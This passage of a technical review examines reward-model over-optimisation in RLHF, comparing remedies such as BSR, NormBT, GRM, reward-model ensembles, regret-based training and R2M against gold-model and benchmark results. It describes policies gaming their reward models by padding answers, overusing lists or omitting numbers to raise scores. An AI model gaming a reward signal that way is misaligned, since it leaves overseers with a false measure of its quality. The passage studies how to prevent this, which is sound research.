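For the ranking tests, Hong and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has four responses from a pool of 17 language models. After they removed duplicates, 62,282 prompts remained. They used ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, as the gold model. The training set had 51,200 prompts, each with two of its four responses, and ArmoRM's scores determined which one was labeled preferred.

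They built reward models from two families of open language models, Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion), and tested them on four kinds of held-out data:

- The other two responses to each training prompt.
- Responses from the same pool of models to new prompts.
- Responses to the training prompts from four models outside the pool: Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Mistral-7B.
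- Responses from those four models to new prompts.

The last test is the closest to policy training, because the policy in this study was a Qwen model and no Qwen models produced the training responses.

Besides plain Bradley-Terry and BSR, the comparison included three other losses, each of which should affect hidden-state length differently. The hinge loss penalises a pair only until the preferred response leads by a set margin, so it does not push the gap any wider. The normalised loss divides the score by the hidden state's length, so the hidden state affects the score only through its direction. The DR loss, taken from earlier work on reasoning models, adds terms that separately raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected response's. Hong and colleagues expected the DR loss to make hidden-state lengths even more uneven.

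These are the values of Kendall's tau, measured against ArmoRM's rankings, when both the prompts and the response models were new:

| Reward model | Plain | Hinge | Normalised | DR | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
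| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.611 |

BSR did best with every model, but its lead over the plain loss was less than 0.001 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the increase from 0.587 to 0.611 is equivalent to accuracy rising from 79.4 to 80.5 per cent, or about 12 more correctly ranked pairs per thousand.

The source of the responses and the size of the reward model both affected tau more than BSR did. On new prompts with responses from the familiar pool, the plain 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had a tau of 0.705, which fell by 0.118 when the responses came from new models. With BSR the drop was 0.110, so the penalty barely reduced it, and much of BSR's benefit was already present with familiar response models. Going from 1 to 3 billion parameters raised the plain Llama model's tau by 0.102, nearly five times as much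 as BSR added to the larger model.

The size of the gain for the larger Qwen model is uncertain too. On the training prompts with new response models, BSR raised tau only from 0.592 to 0.599. With new prompts as well, the plain model's tau fell slightly, as one would expect, but the BSR model's rose to 0.611, and there is no obvious reason why unfamiliar prompts should help. Hong and colleagues trained their reward models with four random seeds (different random starting conditions), but the full results give one number per test without the spread between seeds, so readers can't tell how much of this is noise. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's gains were steadier, at 0.021 to 0.023 on all three tests that involved new prompts or new response models.

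The comparison losses give mixed support to the hidden-state explanation. DR was expected to make hidden-state lengths more uneven, and it did worse than the plain loss throughout. The hinge loss removes the incentive to keep lengthening hidden states, yet it helped the Llama models only slightly on new response models and made the larger Qwen model worse. The normalised loss ignores length and did worst everywhere. Hong and colleagues infer that length carries useful information and that restraining it mildly works better than removing it. They may be right, but this makes the explanation harder to test, because a bad result from removing length no longer counts against it.

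### The policies and their gold scores

To test whether the better rankings helped a policy, Hong and colleagues trained two policies with RLOO, one against the plain 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward model and the other against its BSR counterpart. Both policies started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already trained to follow instructions on UltraChat dialogues. Training ran for five passes through the prompts, with two responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. ArmoRM scored both policies at regular intervals.

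Both policies' gold scores climbed steeply in the first half of training. In the second half, the gold score of the policy trained against the plain reward model stalled, even though the score from that reward model kept rising. With BSR, the gold score continued to improve. The plot of the second half covers only the range from 0.85 to 1.00 on a normalised scale, so both policies had made most of their gains before they diverged. The plain reward model produced mild over-optimisation, with a plateau instead of the steep fall that Gao and colleagues saw with small reward models.

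The comparison used only two policies, one for each reward model. Reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, and one run per reward model isn't enough to estimate by how much. The four reward model seeds don't help, because policy training adds its own variation. A difference this late and this small could disappear or grow if someone repeated the experiment.

Reward scale is another possible explanation, because both policies had the same KL coefficient and RLOO does not rescale the scores. If BSR had made the gaps between scores much smaller, its policy might have avoided over-optimisation simply by staying closer to the starting policy.

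The plots give some idea of how much this could matter. Under the plain reward model, the average reward rose from about 1 to 3 while the KL divergence reached about 17.5. Under the BSR model, the reward rose from about −0.75 to 1 and the divergence reached about 15. The difference in reward level between the runs is irrelevant, because RLOO only compares responses to the same prompt. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty reached about 0.88 in the plain run, or 44 per cent of the 2-point gain in reward, and about 0.75 in the BSR run, or 43 per cent of the 1.75-point gain.

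Reward scale therefore probably explains little of the gap, though average rewards are only a rough guide to spread. The policy trained against the plain model moved somewhat further from the starting point, and Hong and colleagues plotted gold scores against training time, not KL divergence, so part of the gap could come from comparing the policies at different distances. Several runs per reward model, compared on a common reward scale and at equal KL divergence, would resolve most of this uncertainty.

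Average reward rose almost as much with BSR as under the plain model, though one might expect a much smaller rise if BSR worked mainly by compressing extreme scores. The most visible change was in the level of the scores, which can't affect RLOO. If the gold-score difference is real, it must come from changes in how the reward model ranks or spaces responses to the same prompt.

Hong and colleagues saw a further sign of stability in how the two runs progressed. With the plain reward model, the policy's KL divergence jumped early, before the reward had increased much, while with BSR the reward rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. This observation also rests on one run of each kind.

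### An 8-billion-parameter test without a gold model

Hong and colleagues then applied BSR to a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B, using the public preference dataset Skywork. No gold model had labelled this dataset, so the results can't show how well a policy matches gold preferences. For the plain model, they used a checkpoint that the Skywork team had released rather than training their own, so differences in training settings could account for some of the results.

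The reward models were tested on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses as well as their content. In easy pairs, the better response also has the more appealing style. In normal pairs, both have the same style. In hard pairs, the worse response has the more appealing style, for example because it is longer or has more formatting, so a reward model has to rely on content to rank them correctly.

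| Reward model | Hard accuracy | Normal accuracy | Easy accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| BSR, λ = 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| BSR, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| BSR, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Hard accuracy rose with λ and easy accuracy fell by a similar amount, so overall accuracy barely changed. The gain reported in the abstract, of more than 5 per cent over the best 8-billion-parameter reward models on complex tasks, applies only to the hard pairs. BSR seems to have made the reward model less dependent on style without making it better at ranking responses in general. The three BSR rows are the most convincing part of the table, because the trend among them doesn't depend on the other team's checkpoint.

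The trade may still be worthwhile for policy training. RM-Bench found that, among its accuracy measures, hard accuracy correlated most strongly with the resulting policy's performance, while easy accuracy had almost no correlation. A policy can learn to add formatting or length to any response, so a reward model that favours style lets it raise its score easily. Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 for policy training as a compromise between hard and easy accuracy.

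They also measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions the states use. They took the singular values of a table of hidden states, which measure how much the states vary in each direction. They then scaled these values into shares that add up to one and took the exponential of the shares' entropy. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90 and 10 per cent give about 1.4.

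The plain model's effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while the BSR model's was 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues take the plain model's jump as evidence that it had squeezed the training data into too few directions, a sign of overfitting. But the two models had nearly the same effective rank on RM-Bench and differed only on the training data. A different number of passes through that data or a different learning rate might also cause that difference, and the Skywork team chose those settings for the plain model.

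Finally, they trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each 8-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated the resulting policies with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of a reference model. The benchmark adjusts the win rate for response length because automated evaluators tend to favour long responses.

| Policy | Average response length | Length-controlled win rate |
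|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained against the plain model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained against the BSR model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The 7 per cent improvement in win rate reported in the abstract is relative; the absolute increase was 0.61 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each counted as a simple win or loss, the difference would be about five prompts, well within sampling error. Each policy's gain over the starting policy was far larger than the difference between the two.

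The change in length is much clearer, with the policy trained against the BSR model giving responses 39 per cent shorter than those of the policy trained against the plain model, at no loss in win rate. This fits the RM-Bench results, since a reward model that relies less on style should reward padding less. The shorter responses could also reflect weaker optimisation. During training, the average reward rose by around 6 points under the plain model, from −11 to −5, and by around 2 under the BSR model, from −1 to 1. The KL coefficient was 0.05 in both cases, so a difference in reward scale is a much more serious concern here than in the gold-model experiment.

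### Later tests of BSR and related penalties

The later evidence on BSR is less favourable. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, the plain model averaged 72.25 per cent accuracy and the BSR model 72.23 per cent. BSR raised accuracy by about one point on safety and lowered it by about one point on reasoning. On the two chat categories, the two models' scores were identical to two decimal places, which suggests that the penalty barely changed the reward model.

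This suggests that BSR does not always help, especially with small reward models. It does not refute the earlier findings, because RewardBench has no gold model and does not isolate responses from unfamiliar models, and because BSR also had almost no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the gold-model tests.

Xie and colleagues agree that the Bradley-Terry loss can push hidden states too far apart, but propose a different remedy. They show that the strength of a pair's training update depends on how wrong the reward model is about the pair and how far apart its two hidden states are. For the head, the size of the update is exactly the product of the two. Suppose two pairs have the same predicted reward gap, but the hidden states are 2 units apart in the first pair and 10 in the second. The second pair then changes the head five times as much. Pairs that differ by one subtle mistake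 tend to have similar hidden states, so the reward model learns least from them even though they need the most careful comparison.

The proposed method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's distance. With an average distance of 5, the two pairs in the example get weights of 2.5 and 0.5, and their updates become equal. NormBT raised the RewardBench average to 73.57 per cent and reasoning accuracy from 75.41 to 80.71. It also improved the average by 1.2 to 1.7 points in three other combinations of starting model and dataset.

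Two of their other comparisons bear on the idea that long hidden states or wide score gaps are the main problem. Standardising the hidden state before the head, which largely removes differences in length, left the average at 72.25 per cent. Label smoothing treats each preference label as slightly uncertain. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap (about 2.2 points if the assumed chance of a wrong label is 10 per cent), so training no longer pushes gaps to widen without limit. Smoothing reduced the average to 69.95 per cent, so restricting gaps was evidently not enough to improve the reward model's rankings.

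*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a negative result, for the pair-sum penalty in the TRL library. In a 7-billion-parameter reward model that judges responses to images as well as text, accuracy generally fell as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1, and the final model omits the penalty. Because the penalty acts only on the midpoint of each pair's scores, this result is only weak evidence about penalties on individual scores, but it shows that centring scores can make rankings worse.

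Neither study trained a policy against a BSR reward model and checked it with a gold model. Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with a gold model, using best-of-n sampling with up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on the full dataset from which they drew their 80,000 pairs. Responses selected with NormBT had higher gold scores than those selected with the plain loss, label smoothing or two losses that use the size of each preference. The largest KL divergence was about 5, less than a third of what the policies in the BSR experiment reached, so the test does not show whether the advantage would last through a long reinforcement learning run.

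## Other ways to make a reward model hold up: text-generation losses, ensembles and retraining

Hong and colleagues tried to make reward models more reliable by penalising their scores. Other researchers have used text-generation losses to preserve the reward model's ability to write text, combined several reward models into an ensemble, or updated the reward model while the policy trains. Text-generation losses and ensembles did well in gold-model tests in 2023 and 2024, and in some of those tests the gold score never fell. But ensembles left several kinds of over-optimisation in place with human preference data, and they did worse than a single, stronger reward model in a 2026 gold-model comparison.

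### Keeping the ability to write text

Turning a language model into a reward model requires a new output layer, or head. The head starts with random weights, so early in training it sends poor corrections back through the network. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that these corrections distort the hidden states' general knowledge of language, which the reward model needs to score unfamiliar prompts and responses.

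A small test partly supports this. It compared two reward models trained on 8,000 pairs, one with only its head trained and the other with the whole network trained. Training the whole network raised accuracy on familiar data from 62.2 to 66.1 per cent, but lowered it from 68.8 to 65.1 per cent on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On MT-Bench, which uses human votes on chatbot answers, accuracy was almost the same (67.6 and 67.7 per cent).

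Their generalizable reward model (GRM) keeps the old output layer next to the new head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss

The text-generation loss rises if the hidden states lose information that helps to predict text. Yang and colleagues tried three versions, two of them adapted from DPO. The simplest did best with 40,000 training pairs, and it uses only the preferred response:

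text-generation loss = log(1 + e^(−b log p))

Here p is the probability that the old output layer gives to the preferred response, b is 0.1 and α is 0.01.

Even with an α of 0.01, the text-generation loss is not negligible, because p is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. If a response has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 37 per cent, log p is about −100. The text-generation loss is then about 10 and adds 0.1 to the total, compared with 0.69 from the Bradley-Terry loss when the reward model scores both responses equally. At this length the formula is almost the same as −0.1 × log p, a tenth of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so GRM should behave like a reward model with ordinary fine-tuning at a weight of 0.001. When Yang and colleagues tried that weight with 400,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 80.2 per cent, against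 79.8 with their own formula, so the unusual form of the loss seems to matter little.

The GRM paper derives its loss from a hypothetical setup in which a reward model trains against a policy optimized to exploit it. Under some assumptions, the solution contains a DPO term and a fine-tuning term. However, the derivation concerns the policy implied by the reward model's own scores, and GRM replaces that policy with a separate output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

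These are the accuracies of reward models built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model:

| Training pairs | Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Plain | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Plain | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
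| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

GRM helped more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, as it should if it preserves general knowledge.

For the gold-model test, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of preference data. They used it to label 20,000 pairs, then trained reward models on these labels, starting from either the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model or a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The policy was always a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

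In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the Mistral version of GRM raised the gold score by 1.5. The plain Mistral reward model raised it by only 0.5, and its gold score fell once the KL divergence passed about 4. The methods differed more under PPO. With the plain reward model and the other alternatives, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward model's own score kept rising, whereas with GRM both scores rose. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so differences in reward scale can't have changed the balance between reward and penalty, which might have happened in the BSR experiment.

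Yang and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random 25 per cent of the training pairs. Over-optimisation got worse with most of the other reward models. With GRM, the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall significantly in both best-of-n sampling and PPO.

The largest gain may be overstated because the reward model and the gold model both came from Mistral 7B models. A loss that keeps a reward model close to its starting point could make it share more of the gold model's strengths and errors. The Gemma reward models don't have this problem, and GRM still beat the alternatives there, though by less. PPO ran for only one pass through the 20,000 prompts, so we don't know whether GRM's gold score would have fallen with more training.

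### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy should find it harder to exploit several of them at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k that k reward models give to a response:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- Worst case: the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- Variance penalty: mean − λ × variance of r₁ to r_k

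An invented example with three reward models and λ = 0.5 shows how they differ:

| Response | Individual scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| B | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| C | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Suppose A is the best response, but one reward model overrates B so badly that B has a higher mean score than A. Using the worst-case score or a variance penalty ranks A above B. But if all three reward models overrate C, every rule ranks C first.

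The worst case and the variance penalty also depend on the scale and level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not fully determine. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalises disagreement more heavily when scores are widely spread. The worst case only makes sense if the reward models share the same level. If one model scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do, it will nearly always supply the minimum, and the others will rarely affect the result. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pair-sum penalty now available in TRL for this reason.

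Coste and colleagues followed the OpenAI design with open models. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main reward models had 44 million. They trained the five members of each ensemble on the same 46,000 pairs but with different random seeds, which changed the head's starting weights and the order of the data. In some experiments they swapped 25 per cent of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at least that much.

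In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles beat the average single reward model's gold score by about 30 per cent with correct labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's worst-case score or penalising variance among its members led to no over-optimisation, but using the mean led to some when labels were noisy. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case score and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the gold score considerably lower.

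The 75 per cent gain makes the improvement sound larger than it was, because a percentage change in gold score depends on where zero falls on the scale. Responses chosen with the variance penalty had higher gold scores than those chosen by single reward models on only 58 per cent of prompts. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy, this win rate rose to 74 per cent, so using an ensemble seems to be more than a way to avoid training larger reward models.

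The variance of the ensemble members' scores fits the researchers' explanation. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20 per cent when the policy trained with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some members scored too highly.

Coste and colleagues also found that validation loss did not predict which of their single reward models would over-optimise. The model with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models with equal loss should be equally robust, although the losses of these models differed only slightly.

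Their sample answers show that a good gold score does not guarantee accuracy. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model answered Seattle-Tacoma, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty repeated itself less but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre, so the repetitive answer, which said 10 miles, was much closer.

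Running several full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by having several heads share one network. In a PPO test with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, training against a network with three heads led to gold scores similar to those from training against three separate reward models.

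### Mistakes that every member makes

The members of these ensembles all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made them too alike. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles of five that differed in pretraining with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

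Eisenstein and colleagues did not use a gold model to label the data. They trained reward models on human preferences for an assistant task and for summaries of Reddit posts. For news summaries, they trained reward models to check facts against the article. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the smaller ones. Because the larger model might share the smaller ones' errors, they also used PaLM 2 as an LLM judge.

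Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better than single reward models or ensembles that shared a pretraining run. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, choosing summaries by the ensemble's mean score gave a win rate of 90 per cent over the starting policy, as judged by the larger T5 model. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for single reward models. In reinforcement learning, the larger T5 model's score fell in many runs with single reward models or ensembles that shared a pretraining run. With different pretraining seeds, it fell only for the smallest reward models. PaLM 2's verdicts showed more over-optimisation than the T5 model's scores did.

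Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes on responses unlike those in the preference data. Preference pairs provide little information about how to score such responses, so the scores depend heavily on the features of text learned in pretraining, which these models share. Changing the pretraining seed changes the starting weights. It also changes the text each model sees, because no pretraining run got through its whole corpus.

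Eisenstein and colleagues observed that reward models from the same pretraining run share mistakes. When one of these models picked the best of n responses, the others also gave its choice a high score, but reward models from different pretraining runs scored it much lower.

A standard formula shows why this limits an ensemble. If each member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k members has variance

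s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

An ensemble of five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 has 84 per cent of a single model's error variance. At a correlation of 0.4, it has 52 per cent. Adding more models can't reduce the share below the correlation itself, so at 0.8 at least 80 per cent of the variance would remain.

Using different pretraining runs didn't make the ensemble members different enough to prevent every problem. About 8 per cent of the responses in the assistant data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, policies trained against individual members had changed in the same direction. A variance penalty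 can't help much here because it responds to disagreement, and the members agreed.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the best policy for the members' average reward. This is also the best policy for the gold reward if the members' errors cancel out, but if they share a bias, adding members only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

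Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between ways of combining the scores. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse. In earlier experiments by Coste and colleagues, cautious rules like this one clearly beat the mean in several tests, especially with noisy labels. One likely reason is that their small reward models made larger individual errors, which cautious rules can filter out. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries with their smaller reward models.

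### Ensembles in a 2026 comparison

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, included ensembles in a gold-model comparison of several remedies. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy without a KL penalty and ran each method with five seeds. These are the highest gold scores that the methods reached, measured as improvements over the starting policy:

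| Method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, PPO | 1.20 |
| Single reward model, GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 |
| Worst plausible reward | 0.79 |
| Worst plausible regret | 1.43 |

The ensembles did worse than the single reward model, but they were built from weaker models. Their five members were small models such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, trained for one pass on gold-labelled pairs, while the single reward model was a larger DeBERTa that already worked as a reward model before training on such pairs. The members came from five different pretrained models, so by the reasoning of Eisenstein and colleagues they should have been unusually diverse, but diversity evidently could not make up for their weakness. An ensemble of several DeBERTa reward models would have been a fairer test of ensembling.

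The methods in the last two rows of the table use one reward model and assume that its scores could be wrong by up to a set amount. Training for the worst plausible reward chooses the policy that would do best if the errors were as damaging as possible. This did badly because it penalises the policy for concentrating on any response, however highly the reward model ranks it. Training for the worst plausible regret minimises how far the policy could fall short of the best policy under the same errors. In practice, it gives a bonus to responses that score highly but that the policy rarely produces.

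The regret method's 1.43 is promising, but Wang, Liu and Blanchet tuned its settings with the gold model, which a developer working with human preferences couldn't do. They repeated the comparison with a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, rather than the main test's 85.7 per cent. This time the methods scored similarly, since few errors remained to correct.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

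The direct way to deal with unfamiliar responses is to label them and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues did this in their iterated RLHF experiment, using a gold model both to label responses and to judge the results. Restarting from the original policy in every round worked best there, perhaps because a policy carried over from the previous round keeps behaviours it learned by exploiting an older reward model.

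New labels are expensive. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a method called R2M that updates the reward model at every training step without any. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, which change as the policy trains:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the system stores its final-layer hidden states for each one.
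2. The reward model reads the prompt and response as usual and produces its own final hidden state.
3. An added attention layer uses that state to pick out relevant information from the policy's hidden states.
4. The reward head scores a weighted mixture of the original state and the new information.
5. After the policy's update, the system trains the attention layer and the reward head. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, which keeps the cost low.

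The weight on the original state at step t of T is (1 + cos(πt/T))/2 or a set minimum, whichever is larger. It starts at 1, so the reward model uses only its original state at first. If the minimum is low enough, the weight falls to 0.5 halfway through training and about 0.15 three quarters of the way through.

Huang and colleagues chose this design because a policy's hidden states carry information about preferences. In the deeper layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states, on average, than responses with different labels. Responses with similar hidden states also tended to receive similar reward scores.

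The weak point is the training signal in step 5. R2M treats the highest-reward response in each group as preferred and the lowest as rejected, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss, so the reward model is trained on its own rankings. If it wrongly ranks a padded answer first, the update raises that answer's score even further above the lowest-ranked one. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger, that policies and evaluators which adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

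Rewards within a group tend to become nearly identical late in training, so Huang and colleagues add a second term to the update, with a weight of 0.3, to spread them out. The term standardises the rewards in the group, converts them into probabilities and penalises the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal. But standardising removes the scale, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same penalty as rewards of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The term can make one response stand out from the rest of its group, but only the Bradley-Terry term directly widens the gaps between rewards.

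Adding R2M to RLOO raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent and the length-controlled win rate by 2.9 to 6.1 per cent. The smaller length-controlled gains suggest that longer responses account for part of the improvement. On Reddit summaries, the win rate rose by 6.3 per cent. AlpacaEval 2 relies on an LLM judge, so its results can't show whether R2M prevents over-optimisation. Testing against a gold model is especially important here because R2M trains on its own judgements.

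### Where each method assumes the errors come from

The methods make different assumptions about why reward models fail, and each leaves some errors in place:

| Method | Assumed source of errors | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Fine-tuning damages general knowledge of language | Misleading patterns in the preference pairs |
| Ensembles | Accidents of training that differ between members | Mistakes that all members make |
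| Iterated retraining | The original pairs lack the policy's new responses | Mistakes that the labeller makes |
| R2M | The policy changes while the reward model stays fixed | Responses that the reward model already ranks wrongly |

If GRM works by protecting general knowledge, it should help most when there are few preference pairs to learn from. This fits the results with Mistral reward models, where the version of GRM with a simple linear head raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 10.1 percentage points with 40,000 pairs and by 3.2 points with 400,000. But almost any method that limits overfitting would show the same pattern, so this doesn't establish that damage from the random head is the cause.

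The noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues support the assumption behind ensembles, that their members make different errors. All five members trained on the same wrong labels, yet ensembles helped more than they did with correct labels. The random label errors must have affected the members differently, for example because each one memorised different pairs.

The remaining problems in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues have more than one cause. In the assistant data, preferred and rejected responses contained lists about equally often. There was no obvious reason in the labels to favour lists, so the reward models must have all extrapolated badly in the same way. Iterated retraining is the natural correction, because it collects comparisons of the policy's new, list-heavy responses. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training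 exaggerated this pattern. New labels would correct this only if annotators marked summaries down once they became too long.

None of these methods corrects a consistent mistake by the annotators. If people overrate confident answers, for example, retraining adds more labels with the same bias. A gold-model experiment can't reveal this problem, because the gold model is both the source of the labels and the standard for judging responses.

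## Why a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model that ranks every pair of responses as the gold model does can still improve a policy very slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and report experiments in which less accurate reward models raised the gold score faster early in training.

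The proofs show that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the researchers built the slowest reward model in their experiments to teach slowly.

### Reward variance

For a given prompt and policy, reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score:

reward variance = average of (score − average score)²

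The averages are taken over responses sampled from the policy. Reward variance also equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the responses that the policy tends to write. Suppose a policy writes only two responses, each half the time, and they score 0.5 and 0.4. The variance is 0.0025, whatever score the reward model would give to a third response that the policy never writes. Accuracy does not depend on how large the gaps between scores are.

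PPO, RLOO and GRPO are all policy gradient methods. They estimate how the average reward would change with each of the policy's parameters, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. The simplest possible policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The gradient for that logit is

probability of the response × (its score − average score)

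If all the likely responses score close to the average, the bracketed term is close to zero for each of them. For the unlikely responses, the probability is close to zero. The product of the two is therefore tiny for every response, and the policy hardly changes.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

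| Response | Gold score | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Worst | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly and has a reward variance of 0.00007. Reward model B ranks two of the three pairs correctly and has a variance of 0.67.

The average score is zero in every column, so each logit's gradient is a third of the response's score. After one small step of size s, the effect on the average gold score works out like this:

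1. A changes the three logits by 0.0033s, 0 and −0.0033s. B changes them by 0.33s, −0.33s and 0.
2. The gradient of the average gold score is 0.33, 0 and −0.33.
3. Multiplying each change by the matching gradient and adding up gives a rise of 0.0022s under A and 0.11s under B.

The first step under B therefore raises the gold score 50 times as much as the first step under A. If training continues in very small steps without a KL penalty, the average gold score reaches 0.5 after about 3.1 units of time (step size times number of steps) under B and about 250 under A. Training directly on the gold scores would take about 2.5 units.

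By the time the gold score reaches 0.5 under B, B's mistake has led the policy to write the worst response 19 per cent of the time and the middle one only 11 per cent. Without a KL penalty, this eventually stops mattering because the policy comes to write the best response almost every time. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy under B still writes the worst response 24 per cent of the time and has a gold score of 0.42. A policy trained on the gold scores with the same coefficient would reach 0.58.

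In this example, A is the gold model with its scores divided by 100, so multiplying them by 100 would eliminate the slowdown. The theorems also cover cases that rescaling can't fix.

### What the theorems prove

All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Two of them also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every response to every prompt, so what it learns about one response doesn't carry over to similar ones.

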